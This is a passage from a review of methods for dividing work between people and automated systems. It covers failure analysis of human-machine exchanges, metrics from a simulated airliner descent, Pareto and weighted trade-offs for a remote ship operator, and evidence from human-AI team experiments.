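Two more experts evaluated an interface for the mixed pattern. The researchers say the evaluations confirmed that people prefer different levels for different stages, depending on the situation, but that nobody has yet fully evaluated the pattern's claims. They are right to be cautious, because although four experts can give good reasons why a single level doesn't suit a whole mission, their preferences don't show that operators would avoid confusion about who is in control during a real emergency. Finding that out would take an experiment with more operators and some deliberate failures.

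### Tracing failures between two decision loops

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look for ways the team could fail, whereas a pattern describes how it should work. "Left shifting" means moving the analysis earlier in development. Their method draws an OODA loop for the person beside one for the machine, as LaMonica and colleagues did in 2022. The loops can run at very different speeds. Arrows between them mark each exchange, such as a recommendation from the machine to the person.

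The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the activities and decisions of the person and the machine.
2. Find every exchange between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each exchange.
4. Describe what these failures would mean in this particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For step 3, Larwood and colleagues use sets of questions that they call "lenses". One lens asks whether people will use the machine's output as its designers intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. Another asks about the machine:

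- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does it give the same answer when it gets the same input again?
- Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the answer?
- How does it deal with uncertainty, and how does it report its own?
- Does its performance fall gradually near the limits of the conditions it was designed for?

Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends changes to the landing schedule. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a busy air traffic controller missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

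In the example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each assess the situation and work out where to put the aircraft in the landing sequence. The software then recommends its sequence, and the controller decides whether to use it. The analysts find three possible failures in this exchange: the recommendation may keep changing, the controller may not be able to understand it, or understanding it may take too long.

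The analysts trace the second of these failures, a recommendation that the controller can't understand, forward to its effects and back to its possible causes. In this emergency, the software gives the controller no benefit. If the failure keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the software or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The failure may occur because the data lie at the edge of the conditions that the software can handle, or because small changes in the data make the recommended sequence change too often.

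The remedies depend on the cause. Engineers could warn the controller when conditions approach the software's limits, though such conditions can be hard to detect. They could also test the software in a wider range of conditions than they expect it to meet, make its recommendations easier to understand, and train controllers to judge when to trust them. Supervisors could watch for unusual patterns in which recommendations controllers accept.

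This method is most useful when the loops run at different speeds. Suppose the software updates its recommendation every 20 seconds, but the controller needs 30 seconds to check one. Each recommendation will change before the controller has finished checking it. An engineer who tested each recommendation separately might find them all good and miss the problem.

The software could keep its recommendation until it found one that was better by a fixed margin. A larger margin would give the controller more time but leave a slightly worse sequence on the screen for longer. If a second aircraft declared an emergency, the software would need to update at once. The diagram would at least show the designers that they have to choose the margin and decide which events override it.

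The analysis can become long. If a system had 20 exchanges from the machine to a person, the six questions about the machine would produce 120 items to consider, and the method doesn't rank them by likelihood or harm. Larwood and colleagues leave the tracing to the analysts' judgement because every system is different. They intend the method to supplement established safety analysis, which analysts could use to rank the failures. They report no trial in which the method helped analysts find failures they would otherwise have missed.

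### Choosing among the methods

None of the four papers reports how many hours it takes to analyze a real system, so readers can compare the effort required only from the steps involved.

| Method | Main effort | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence analysis | Rating every member as performer and supporter for each step, and repeating this after changes | Ways to do the work, and what members must be able to see, predict and direct | One winning competition entry, by a team that included the method's developers |
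| Interdependence and trust analysis | Nine yes-or-no answers for each small task, for each situation | Arrangements that are possible, willing and permitted | Two paired interviews and a focus group of five |
| Team design patterns | Describing each arrangement, and building an interface if experts are to try it | A reusable arrangement with its claimed advantages and disadvantages | Two experts, then two more |
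| Paired-loop failure analysis | Drawing both loops and questioning every exchange | Possible failures with their causes, effects and remedies | An imaginary example |

The interdependence table is probably the best place to start, because it needs no software and quickly shows which steps have no backup. The questions from Delft are worth adding when the work depends on people's preferences or on legal limits. A pattern is easier to discuss with a commander or a buyer than a large colour-coded table. Paired loops are most useful once the designers know what information will pass between the person and the machine.

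A company planning for one operator to supervise several ships could begin with a table for a single turn. Suppose the table shows that the software can't always recognise fishing nets but the operator can. The company could then diagram how the ship requests help and examine how that exchange might fail. If two ships can request help at once, the operator's ability to recognise nets is no longer enough. The company also has to know how long each request takes to answer and how often requests will overlap, which none of these methods can show.

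## Measuring and comparing alternative divisions of work

A company that wants one operator to supervise several ships can simulate the operator's work to estimate how often requests for help will overlap. It can do this for several divisions of work before building any of them. It first has to decide what to measure, and then how much of one aim to give up for another.

In *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) propose metrics for eight problems that a poor division of work can cause, and demonstrate the metrics on a simulated airliner during its descent. The example comes from Kim's 2011 dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*. Eric Johnson's final report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, gives the details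 and results.

### Eight problems and how to measure them

| Problem | Metric in the flight-deck study |
|---|---|
| Workload | Number and combined duration of the pilot's actions, and how long the demand exceeds the pilot's capacity |
| Incoherent roles | Share of functions that belong entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation |
| Responsibility without authority | Number of functions that the automation performs but the pilot answers for, and the monitoring they cause |
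| Interruptions | How often an alert interrupts a checklist or briefing |
| Automation outside its limits | How long the aircraft is off its planned speed or height, or needs to descend faster than its limit |
| Poor fit with how people adapt | The modeller's judgement, without a number |
| Unstable work environment | Percentage of actions that the pilot did not foresee |
| Mission performance | Engine thrust, time to land, and number of air traffic restrictions broken |

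The simplest workload metric counts every action as 1, so pressing a switch counts as much as going through the landing checklist. Measuring the combined duration of the actions partly corrects for this. Neither figure can be calculated by adding up the workload of each function separately, because two functions may need the same reading. If the automation takes over one of them, the pilot still has to take the reading for the other.

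To measure coherence, Kim arranged the work in a hierarchy of 21 functions, from flying and landing safely at the top to details such as controlling the heading at the bottom. If 14 of the 21 functions each belong entirely to one team member or the other, the coherence is 14/21, or 67%. Communication, for example, belongs entirely to neither if the automation receives instructions from air traffic control but the pilot must change the radio frequency. The percentage depends on how the modeller drew the hierarchy, as Johnson's report acknowledges, so it can only be used to compare divisions of work within one model.

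The stability metric separates two kinds of surprise. A pilot may not expect an action at all, such as entering a new route that air traffic control has just ordered, or may know that an action is coming but not when.

### Why responsibility without authority creates work

A pilot who chooses each waypoint on the route knows which one the aircraft is flying towards. If the flight computer moves on to the next waypoint by itself, the pilot is still responsible for where the aircraft goes, so someone has to check which waypoint is active, how far away it is and whether the aircraft is making progress towards it. These checks were unnecessary when the pilot chose each waypoint.

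Kim therefore listed who performs each function and who is accountable for it, and counted the functions where the two differ. The simulation then counted the monitoring actions that these mismatches caused.

The count of mismatches depends on a questionable assumption. Kim treated the automation as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed because it could be certified for these basic tasks. But certification only shows that a system is dependable, and a machine cannot be held accountable for a crash. If the pilot is responsible for these three functions too, the count rises by three for every division of work in the study. The divisions still rank in the same order, but even the most manual one then has mismatches.

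A designer can remove a mismatch by giving the function back to the pilot, or perhaps by making another person or organisation responsible for it. Otherwise the pilot has to spend time monitoring the function. In Kim's simulation, a pilot with too much to do usually dropped monitoring first. The pilot was still responsible, so the mismatch did most harm when the pilot was too busy to check.

### Simulating the work

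The simulation framework is called Work Models that Compute, and *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) is the companion paper on this kind of modelling. The modeller describes the work as a set of actions, each of which reads or changes a value such as airspeed or target altitude. Every action has a duration and a time when it is next due. The program carries out whichever action is due first, calculates when it will be due again, puts it back in the list and moves on to the next.

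For example, the time until a careful pilot next checks progress towards a waypoint is

time until next check = distance to waypoint / maximum airspeed.

With 30 nautical miles to go and a maximum speed of 300 knots, the next check is six minutes away. With 10 miles to go, it is two minutes away. The checks therefore become more frequent as the aircraft gets closer.

Kim limited the simulated pilot to 3, 7 or a practically unlimited 50 actions at once. When a new action would exceed the limit, the program delays or interrupts the least important actions until the pilot has time for them. Monitoring usually had a lower priority than other work.

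Kim also gave the pilot three styles of working, based on a theory by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. An opportunistic pilot deals only with what is immediately necessary, a tactical pilot regularly checks the instruments, and a strategic pilot also looks ahead for problems. All three do the same basic work and differ mainly in how much they monitor.

### Four ways to fly a descent

The simulated aircraft, a Boeing 747-400, descends from 31,000 feet towards Los Angeles. Kim compared four divisions of work:

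- **Highly automated:** air traffic control sends instructions directly to the flight computer, which manages the flight path. No airline used this arrangement at the time.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and enters them into the flight computer, which manages the flight path.
- **Mixed:** the flight computer manages the route over the ground, and the pilot sets targets for height and speed.
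- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets the targets for heading, height and speed, and the autopilot follows them.

Kim tested each division of work in a normal descent and in three kinds of difficulty: a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Each difficulty had three variants, so there were ten flights including the normal descent. Kim repeated these for every combination of the three working styles and three capacities, giving 90 flights for each division of work and 360 in total.

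| Average per flight | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions demanded | 543.3 | 543.6 | 901.7 | 772.5 |
| Coherence | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions with responsibility but no authority | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interrupted procedures | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds off the commanded speed | 146 | 147 | 161 | 157 |
| Seconds off the planned height after a late instruction | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |
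| Seconds needing a faster descent than the limit | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |

The action counts are for a pilot with unlimited capacity, so they measure how many actions the work required, which may be more than a busy pilot would perform.

Sending instructions directly to the computer saved the pilot only about a third of one action per flight. The pilot no longer received the instructions but had to confirm that the computer had received them correctly. The change also added a mismatch and lowered coherence. It would have looked like an improvement if judged only by the number of functions the machine performed.

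The mixed arrangement required the most actions because the pilot had to operate the controls for height and speed, as in mostly manual flight, and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. These actions added up to 2,396 seconds, in a flight planned to last about 1,660 seconds. That is more than 1.4 minutes of work per minute of flight, so the pilot would have to do several things at once. The highly automated arrangement required 1,607 seconds of actions. A compromise between two divisions of work can therefore give a person more work than either of them.

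Johnson's report goes too far in concluding that automation changed the kind of work the pilot did without reducing the total. Mostly manual flight required 42% more actions than highly automated flight. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test pooled pilots with three very different working styles, which probably made a real difference harder to detect. A fairer test would have compared the arrangements separately for each style. In a simulation, researchers can also run more flights if they have too few to tell whether a difference is real.

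### Where the metrics conflicted

The mostly manual arrangement had the clearest roles and no mismatches, and more of its actions were predictable than in the two highly automated arrangements. But it also had five times as many interrupted procedures as they did. Most of the extra interruptions seem to come from a message the automation displays when the aircraft is flying too fast, which appeared more often when the pilot was managing the speed. The choice between the mostly manual arrangement and a highly automated one therefore depends on whether the designer values clear roles more than uninterrupted procedures.

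Performance also depended on what went wrong. After a late instruction to descend, the aircraft had to lose height quickly, but the flight computer had a preset limit on its descent rate. The two more automated arrangements therefore broke more air traffic restrictions. With a tailwind, they broke fewer, because the computer corrected the flight path constantly while a tactical pilot corrected it only once a minute. Averaging these results would hide this difference, which is the most useful information in them.

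The result for late instructions partly follows from how Kim built the model. A pilot can change the computer's limit, but the simulated pilot never noticed the limit. If real pilots noticed it, or if a display warned them, the disadvantage of automation might disappear. Some of the difference in the last row of the table also comes from how the measure is defined, because that row uses the computer's preset limit for the two more automated arrangements and the greatest rate the aircraft can physically achieve for the other two.

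The study presents these results as support for the metrics because they reproduce known problems. This is somewhat circular, since the modellers knew about them when they built the model. But not every result was expected. Kim had predicted that the highly automated arrangement would have higher coherence than the mostly automated one, but it had lower coherence. The unexpected change of route was supposed to overload the pilot, but it added little work overall because the new route had fewer waypoints.

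Pritchett and colleagues warn that designers need to examine the metrics together, since they may conflict. The metrics do not determine which arrangement is best, so designers also need a way to use the figures to choose one.

### Removing the dominated designs

The least controversial step is to discard any dominated design. In the table above, the mostly manual arrangement nearly dominates the mixed one, which is better only on interrupted procedures, by 0.04 per flight. One tiny advantage is enough to keep a design on the Pareto frontier, so a team that keeps adding metrics may be unable to discard anything. It helps to agree beforehand how small a difference the team will ignore.

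When there are many designs and few metrics, keeping only the designs on the frontier can eliminate most of them. *Automated design space exploration for poultry processing systems using discrete-event simulation* (2023) describes simulations of 11,520 layouts for a poultry plant. The engineers compared the layouts on summer performance, winter performance and the number of trimming modules needed, and 27 layouts were on the frontier. The paper adds that the simulation must be accurate enough. If it isn't, the best layout may be among the 11,493 eliminated.

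Sometimes one division of work is better than another on nearly every measure. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), operators helped robots recover from failures while solving Sudoku puzzles as their main task. One method assigned each failure to an operator at random, and the other assigned it adaptively. With the adaptive method, the average failure lasted 258 seconds instead of 313, and the team's success rate rose from 69% to 85%. The operators solved Sudokus at almost the same rate, 1.37 a minute with the adaptive method and 1.38 with random assignment. For practical purposes, random assignment was a dominated design. However, it is a weak baseline, so the result does not show that the adaptive method is better than a sensible fixed rule.

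### Four designs for an operator of four vessels

An invented example shows what happens after this step. A company wants one operator to supervise four vessels and has simulated four designs:

| Design | Operator's time occupied | Response time | Missed failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 85% | 40 s | 2 |
| Approve only critical actions | 55% | 15 s | 3 |
| Timed veto | 60% | 18 s | 6 |
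| Full delegation | 20% | 3 s | 9 |

Lower is better in every column. Missed failures are software mistakes that nobody corrects in time, so the last column depends on both the software and the operator who checks it.

The timed veto is dominated, because approving only critical actions takes less of the operator's time, gives a faster response and misses fewer failures. The other three designs form the Pareto frontier.

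Moving along this frontier from full delegation to approval of critical actions takes another 35% of the operator's time and adds 12 seconds, but prevents six missed failures. Moving on to approval of everything takes another 30% and adds 25 seconds, but prevents only one more. The second step improves safety much less for about as much of the operator's time. Some companies could choose at this point.

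### Adding the measures up

Designers who want a single score first have to put percentages, seconds and failures on the same scale. A common method gives the best design 0 on each measure and the worst 1:

scaled value = (value − best value) / (worst value − best value)

For approval of critical actions, the scaled values are

- time occupied: (55 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.54
- response time: (15 − 3) / (40 − 3) = 0.32
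- missed failures: (3 − 2) / (9 − 2) = 0.14

The designers multiply each value by a weight that represents its importance, and add the results. The weights sum to 1, and the lowest score wins. With weights of 0.25 for time occupied, 0.25 for response time and 0.5 for missed failures, this design scores

0.25 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.29.

The table gives the scores for three sets of weights, in the same order:

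| Weights | Approve everything | Approve only critical actions | Timed veto | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.52 | **0.20** |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.29** | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.9 | **0.10** | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Any design on the frontier can win, depending on the weights. The dominated timed veto never does.

It therefore helps to check how far the weights can change before the preferred design changes. If time occupied and response time have equal weights, approval of critical actions ranks first whenever the weight on missed failures is between about 0.33 and 0.80. Two managers who prefer weights of 0.4 and 0.7 would choose the same design, so they do not need to agree on the weight.

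### What the weights hide

The weights determine how much operator time the company would trade for a missed failure. With the first set, which gives missed failures a weight of 0.2, one more missed failure per 100 adds 0.2/7, or 0.029, to the score. One more percentage point of the operator's time adds 0.4/65, or 0.0062. The company is therefore willing to miss one more failure per 100 to save 4.6% of an operator's time, which is less than three minutes an hour. With the second set, it would have to save about 19% of the operator's time, and with the third 167%, or more than one full-time operator.

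People can argue sensibly about whether preventing a missed failure is worth three minutes an hour, but few could do so about a weight of 0.2. When an analyst chooses the weights alone, they make this decision for the people who would be aboard the other vessel in a collision, probably without noticing.

The trade-off implied by the weights also depends on which designs are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fifth design with hardly any alarms, which occupies 25% of the operator's time, takes 5 seconds to respond and misses 30 failures per 100. Nobody would build it, because full delegation dominates it. But the scale for missed failures now runs from 2 to 30, so the difference between 3 and 9 covers only a small part of it. With the second set of weights, full delegation now wins with a score of 0.13, against 0.23 for approval of critical actions, although neither design has changed. Fixing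 the ends of each scale before listing the designs prevents this, as does discarding dominated designs before calculating the scale.

Weighted sums can also miss a good compromise. Suppose approving only critical actions had occupied 80% of the operator's time, taken 36 seconds and missed 3 failures. No other design in the table would dominate it, but with any set of weights, either approving everything or full delegation would score better. A company that could tolerate three missed failures but couldn't keep its operator busy 85% of the time might still want it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, notes that people have usually reduced problems with several objectives to a single objective. Anyone who does so should look at the whole frontier first.

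### Limits instead of prices

Weighting the measures lets a large enough gain on one make up for any loss on another, which is often wrong. A company may be unwilling to miss 9 failures in 100, however much of the operator's time that would save. It can instead set limits and discard every design that exceeds one of them.

In the example, suppose the operator may be occupied at most 70% of the time and the design may miss at most 5 failures per 100. Approving everything exceeds the first limit, while the timed veto and full delegation exceed the second. Only approval of critical actions meets both limits, so nobody has to weight the operator's workload against missed failures.

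There is a good reason to limit the operator's time rather than put a fixed price on each percentage point. When a person is nearly always busy, requests pile up. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take varying times to deal with. If the operator is busy a fraction u of the time, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per request.

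At 55%, the wait is 1.2 times as long as the time it takes to deal with a request. At 70%, it is 2.3 times as long, and at 85%, 5.7 times. Four vessels won't follow this model exactly, but the pattern is general. Going from 70% to 85% adds far more waiting than going from 55% to 70%, so a single weight per percentage point can't represent the effect.

Limits are value judgements too, and they can be arbitrary. With a limit of 5 missed failures per 100, a design that misses 4.9 passes and one that misses 5.1 fails, though the difference may be due to chance. If the example's 3 missed failures came from 100 simulated failures, the true rate could easily be anywhere from under 1 to more than 8 per 100, so the company could not be confident that the design met the limit. Simulating 1,000 failures is usually easy, and if the design missed 30 of them, the likely range would be roughly 2 to 4.3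 per 100.

Sometimes no design meets all the limits, as would happen if the company allowed only 2 missed failures and kept the limit of 70%. It could then look for a new design, give each operator fewer vessels or relax a limit. Relaxing a limit is reasonable if the people responsible decide to, but not if an analyst does it to make the preferred design pass. If several designs meet the limits, the company can use weights to choose among them, and the limits will already have excluded the worst outcomes.

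*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) combines the quality of a project, its risk and the cost of human work into one score. The researchers trained a rule for switching control between a person and an AI system, and tested it on 4,096 simulated runs from each starting point. The rule scored 4.519 higher than leaving the AI in charge throughout, and 1.351 higher than leaving the person in charge. The score doesn't show whether the gain came from better work, less risk or lower cost, but the paper also reports the project's final quality and how much it fluctuated.

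*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a budget for the cost of involving a person. Its system, FALCON, sends each case either to an AI classifier or to a person, whose accuracy depends on how much work they have already done. It looks for the best way to divide the cases within that budget. A manager can understand and dispute a budget more easily than a weight assigned to the same cost.

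### Letting a computer search for the frontier

If either a person or a robot could do each of 20 tasks, there are more than a million ways to assign them, too many to compare in a table. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that searches among such assignments while people are working. The system monitors the electrical activity of a worker's brain and the state of their eyes, estimates their fatigue with a neural network, and then reassigns tasks.

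The search uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. The program represents each assignment as a string of zeros and ones. It combines parts of different strings, changes some digits at random, and favours the strings that fewest others dominate. After many rounds, its set of assignments approximates the Pareto frontier. Someone still has to choose an assignment from this set or write a rule for choosing one.

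The review notes that such methods need a lot of computation and rely on predefined objectives, which may not suit every worker. Chen and colleagues also found that planning frameworks often need customising for each workplace. However many assignments an algorithm searches, it compares them only on the measures it has been given.

The definition of a measure can also contain a value judgement. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one method that weighs completion time against the worker's physical effort and mental workload, and another that minimises either the fatigue of the whole team or that of an individual. The two goals in the second method can favour different schedules. Suppose one schedule gives two workers fatigue scores of 50 each, and another gives them 80 and 10. The second has the lower total, 90 instead of 100, but the worker who scores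 80 would have good reason to object. The review notes that designers have to consider what a fair division of work is, and they have already made that judgement when they choose total fatigue as one axis of a chart.

### When the simulated operator is wrong

All these calculations depend on how people behave. The simulated pilot in Kim's study kept the same working style for the whole flight and always resumed interrupted tasks correctly. Real pilots sometimes forget to resume a task, so the study could count interruptions but not measure the harm they do when, for example, a pilot leaves a checklist unfinished.

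The simulated air traffic controller was simpler still, and gave most instructions at fixed times. This may explain why, in mostly manual flight with a tailwind, the strategic pilot broke more restrictions than the others even though it monitored the most. The wind probably carried the aircraft ahead of schedule, so it levelled off and waited for an instruction that came too late. A real controller might have noticed and given the instruction sooner.

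People may also use a system differently from how its designer intended. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that books travel. If people use it only for personal trips, the designer can improve results by training it for those trips, even if it gets worse at business travel. That may change what people use it for, so the designer adjusts it again. The paper shows that repeating these adjustments leads to a final design that is better than similar ones but may not be the best possible. The best design therefore depends on what people will choose to delegate, which a table of the machine's abilities does not show.

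For the operator of four vessels, a change in behaviour could remove a design from the frontier. Requiring approval for every action looked safest in the simulation, but in use operators might begin to approve requests without checking them. Their time occupied might fall from 85% to 60% and their response time from 40 seconds to 16, while missed failures rose from 2 to 7. Approving only critical actions would then be better on every measure.

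The company can work out which assumptions matter most before it tests the design with real operators. Approval of critical actions stays within the limits unless operators are occupied for 15% more of their time than the simulation predicted, or miss more than two additional failures per 100. The second margin is small in absolute terms, and staying within it depends on whether operators keep reading the requests they approve. A trial would not test this if it measured only how quickly they approved requests.

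## Testing the design with people

A company that chooses a design by simulation may still not know whether operators will read the requests they approve. To find out, it has to have operators use the system and record what they and the software do together. It also has to decide what to measure, because a design can score well on the obvious measures and still involve a bad trade-off.

### Why the machine's score is not enough

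*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI. In some of them, updates meant to make an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people had learned when the old version tended to fail and the update changed that pattern. Teams also did better when the AI's errors followed a simple, stable pattern that people could anticipate. Engineers often judge a machine by how often it is right on its own, which doesn't measure these effects on the team.

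Suppose a ship's software misjudges 10 encounters in 1,000, all of them in fog. The operator knows this, checks every encounter in fog and catches eight of the errors. A new version misjudges only six, but these errors occur in all kinds of weather, and the operator catches just one. The software's error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but uncaught errors have risen from two to five.

Mission outcomes can mislead too. In *DATAWorks 2021*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses (a US non-profit research organisation), Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) warn that outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. An operator could sleep through a voyage, and the ship would still arrive on time if nothing went wrong.

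### What to measure

The Institute's classification sorts measures into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Examples for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team is able to do when the trial begins | How information can flow, how clear the roles are, whether members' knowledge of the mission fits together |
| Interaction | How members work together during the trial | Shared situation awareness, trust, transfers of tasks and control |
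| Performance | What comes of it | Quality of decisions, success, time taken, resources used |

Evaluators apply the same classes to each person and each machine separately, which helps them trace a bad result to its cause. In one of the briefing's examples, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. If survivors reach the medic too late, the drone's camera may be too weak (capability), or the robot may have been busy when the drone's message arrived (interaction). These problems need different fixes, even though the number of survivors treated could be the same in both cases.

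The classification lists dozens of measures without ranking them or defining what value would be good enough. For some measures, a higher value is not always better. Wojton and colleagues cite research in which performance improved when teammates sometimes stepped into each other's work, but fell when they did so too often. A company testing a ship's control centre would have to choose a few measures, and six would cover most of what it needs: joint performance, errors caught and introduced, workload, situation awareness, trust compared with reliability, and recovery after failure.

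Joint performance is the result that people and machine achieve together, such as the share of encounters that end safely. It should be broken down, because people correct some of the machine's errors and add others:

team's errors = machine's errors − errors caught + errors introduced

Suppose the software alone would get 40 encounters in 1,000 wrong. With one display, operators catch 15 of these errors and introduce none. With another, they catch 30 but introduce 15 new ones by overruling correct turns. The team makes 25 errors with either display, so joint performance doesn't show a difference between them. But operators with the second display catch twice as many of the software's errors, and if the designers could stop them from overruling correct turns, the team would make only 10 errors.

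For workload, Wojton and colleagues mention the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about a task with six subscales. The company could also measure how long each operator is occupied, and should report quiet and busy periods separately, because an operator who is bored for three hours and overwhelmed for ten minutes has an average workload that looks normal. To measure situation awareness, it could pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask where each vessel will be in three minutes. The questions have to be about the situation at that moment. Wickens and colleagues criticised a nuclear plant experiment that instead asked which readings matter.

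The overall rate at which operators accept the software's suggestions doesn't show whether they trust the right ones. If the software is right 90% of the time, operators could match that rate by accepting 90% of its suggestions at random. In 1,000 suggestions, they would then accept 90 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 90 of the 900 right ones, making 180 mistakes where the software alone would have made 100. The company therefore needs to measure separately how often operators accept a suggestion when it is right and how often they accept one when it is wrong.

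Recovery is the time from a failure until the team works normally again. The trial has to continue for a while after each failure, because operators' habits may have changed. For example, an operator who has seen the system make one bad turn might veto good turns for the next week. In one experiment that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, people relied on an AI's advice much less once its accuracy dropped, and their reliance only partly returned when the accuracy did.

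### Setting up the trial

A trial should compare at least two designs that the company might really build, along with two baselines: the person working without the machine and the machine working without the person. Comparing the designs with these baselines shows whether the machine and the person each improve the result. For ships, the company would run the machine-only baseline in a simulator. It may also have to give each person in the person-only group fewer vessels, because nobody can steer four at once, and count the extra staff as a cost.

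Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a rough plan for such a trial with programmers, which they have not run. Participants would fix real problems in open-source software under one of four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, or the two working at different times. The researchers would count the problems solved, the time taken and how often people were right to accept or override the AI. They would also test people without the AI before and after the session. Comparing those results could reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, if the trial lasted long enough for skills to fade.

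The tasks should include some that the machine handles badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment from 2023 in which consultants with an AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within the AI's abilities. On a task just outside them, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower with the AI. Testing only the first kind of task would have missed this drop. For the ship, the failures should include a vessel that the software doesn't detect, a false alarm and a complete loss of the automation, since the operator has to respond differently to each.

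Participants also need enough time to form habits. In simulated rescue missions that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, people used a machine's autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it. A half-hour trial would therefore mostly measure how careful beginners are. Several sessions would be better, with most of the failures in the later ones. If the same operators try both designs, habits from one may carry over to the other, so a long trial probably needs a separate group for each design, and therefore more participants.

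The company should also set its limits before it sees the results. If it has said that operators may miss at most 5 failures in 100, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that 7 is acceptable.

### What experiments with AI have found

The baselines matter because people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. It is positive when the combination did better.

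In 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 420 papers and found almost the same pattern:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Comparisons that also tested the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
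| Combination against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The earlier experiments mostly used classifiers and other systems that predate today's language models, but there is no sign that newer models have closed the gap. There is also no good evidence that the gap has grown, because the 95% confidence interval for the newer figure (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the older one.

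Results varied widely around the averages. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found losses when people and AI made decisions and gains when they created content. Working together, a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for anyone who allocates functions carefully, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

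The newer figure warrants caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (under 9%) included the AI alone, so most researchers never checked whether the person was adding anything. AI agents also searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The human researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. When they excluded eight outlying experiments, the gap shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

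Comparing a team with the better of the person and the AI working alone is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher scorer may just have been lucky. If the two were equally good and each average came from 50 independent measurements, picking the higher average would raise the baseline by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the result.

A more serious objection is that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave feedback. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12),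 while in the others they did worse (−0.17), though both figures are compatible with no effect. When the AI also explained its answers, the difference was larger (+0.3 with feedback, −0.31 without).

Explanations plausibly help most when people can find out whether they were good, but no study in the set varied feedback alone, and only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overestimated their AI teammates and never fully learned the teammates' strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated exposure and feedback. Longer trials with feedback are a good idea, but they will not necessarily produce a better team. The feedback in a trial also has to match what people will get at work. An operator at sea seldom learns that a turn they approved was unnecessary, so telling them each time in a trial would make their performance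 look better than it will be at sea.

A company may still need the person even when the machine scores higher alone. These analyses compare performance on tasks that researchers chose, while an operator may be there mainly to handle a failure that happens once a year. IMO's code requires the ship to have a responsible human master in any case. But if the machine does better alone in routine work, human control reduces routine performance, and the company should know by how much.

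### Three tiers of evaluation

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers can't run one for every version of the software. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would test the system alone on benchmarks, then with substitutes for people, such as AI models trained to behave like users, and finally with real participants.

| Tier | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
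|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Whether the machine is capable enough to be worth testing further | What people will do with its answers |
| Simulated people | Whether a design has obvious faults, such as requests that arrive faster than anyone could answer | Whether people will become tired, bored or careless |
| Real participants | How these people work with this design in the conditions tested | How other people will use it after years, or in failures that the trial left out |

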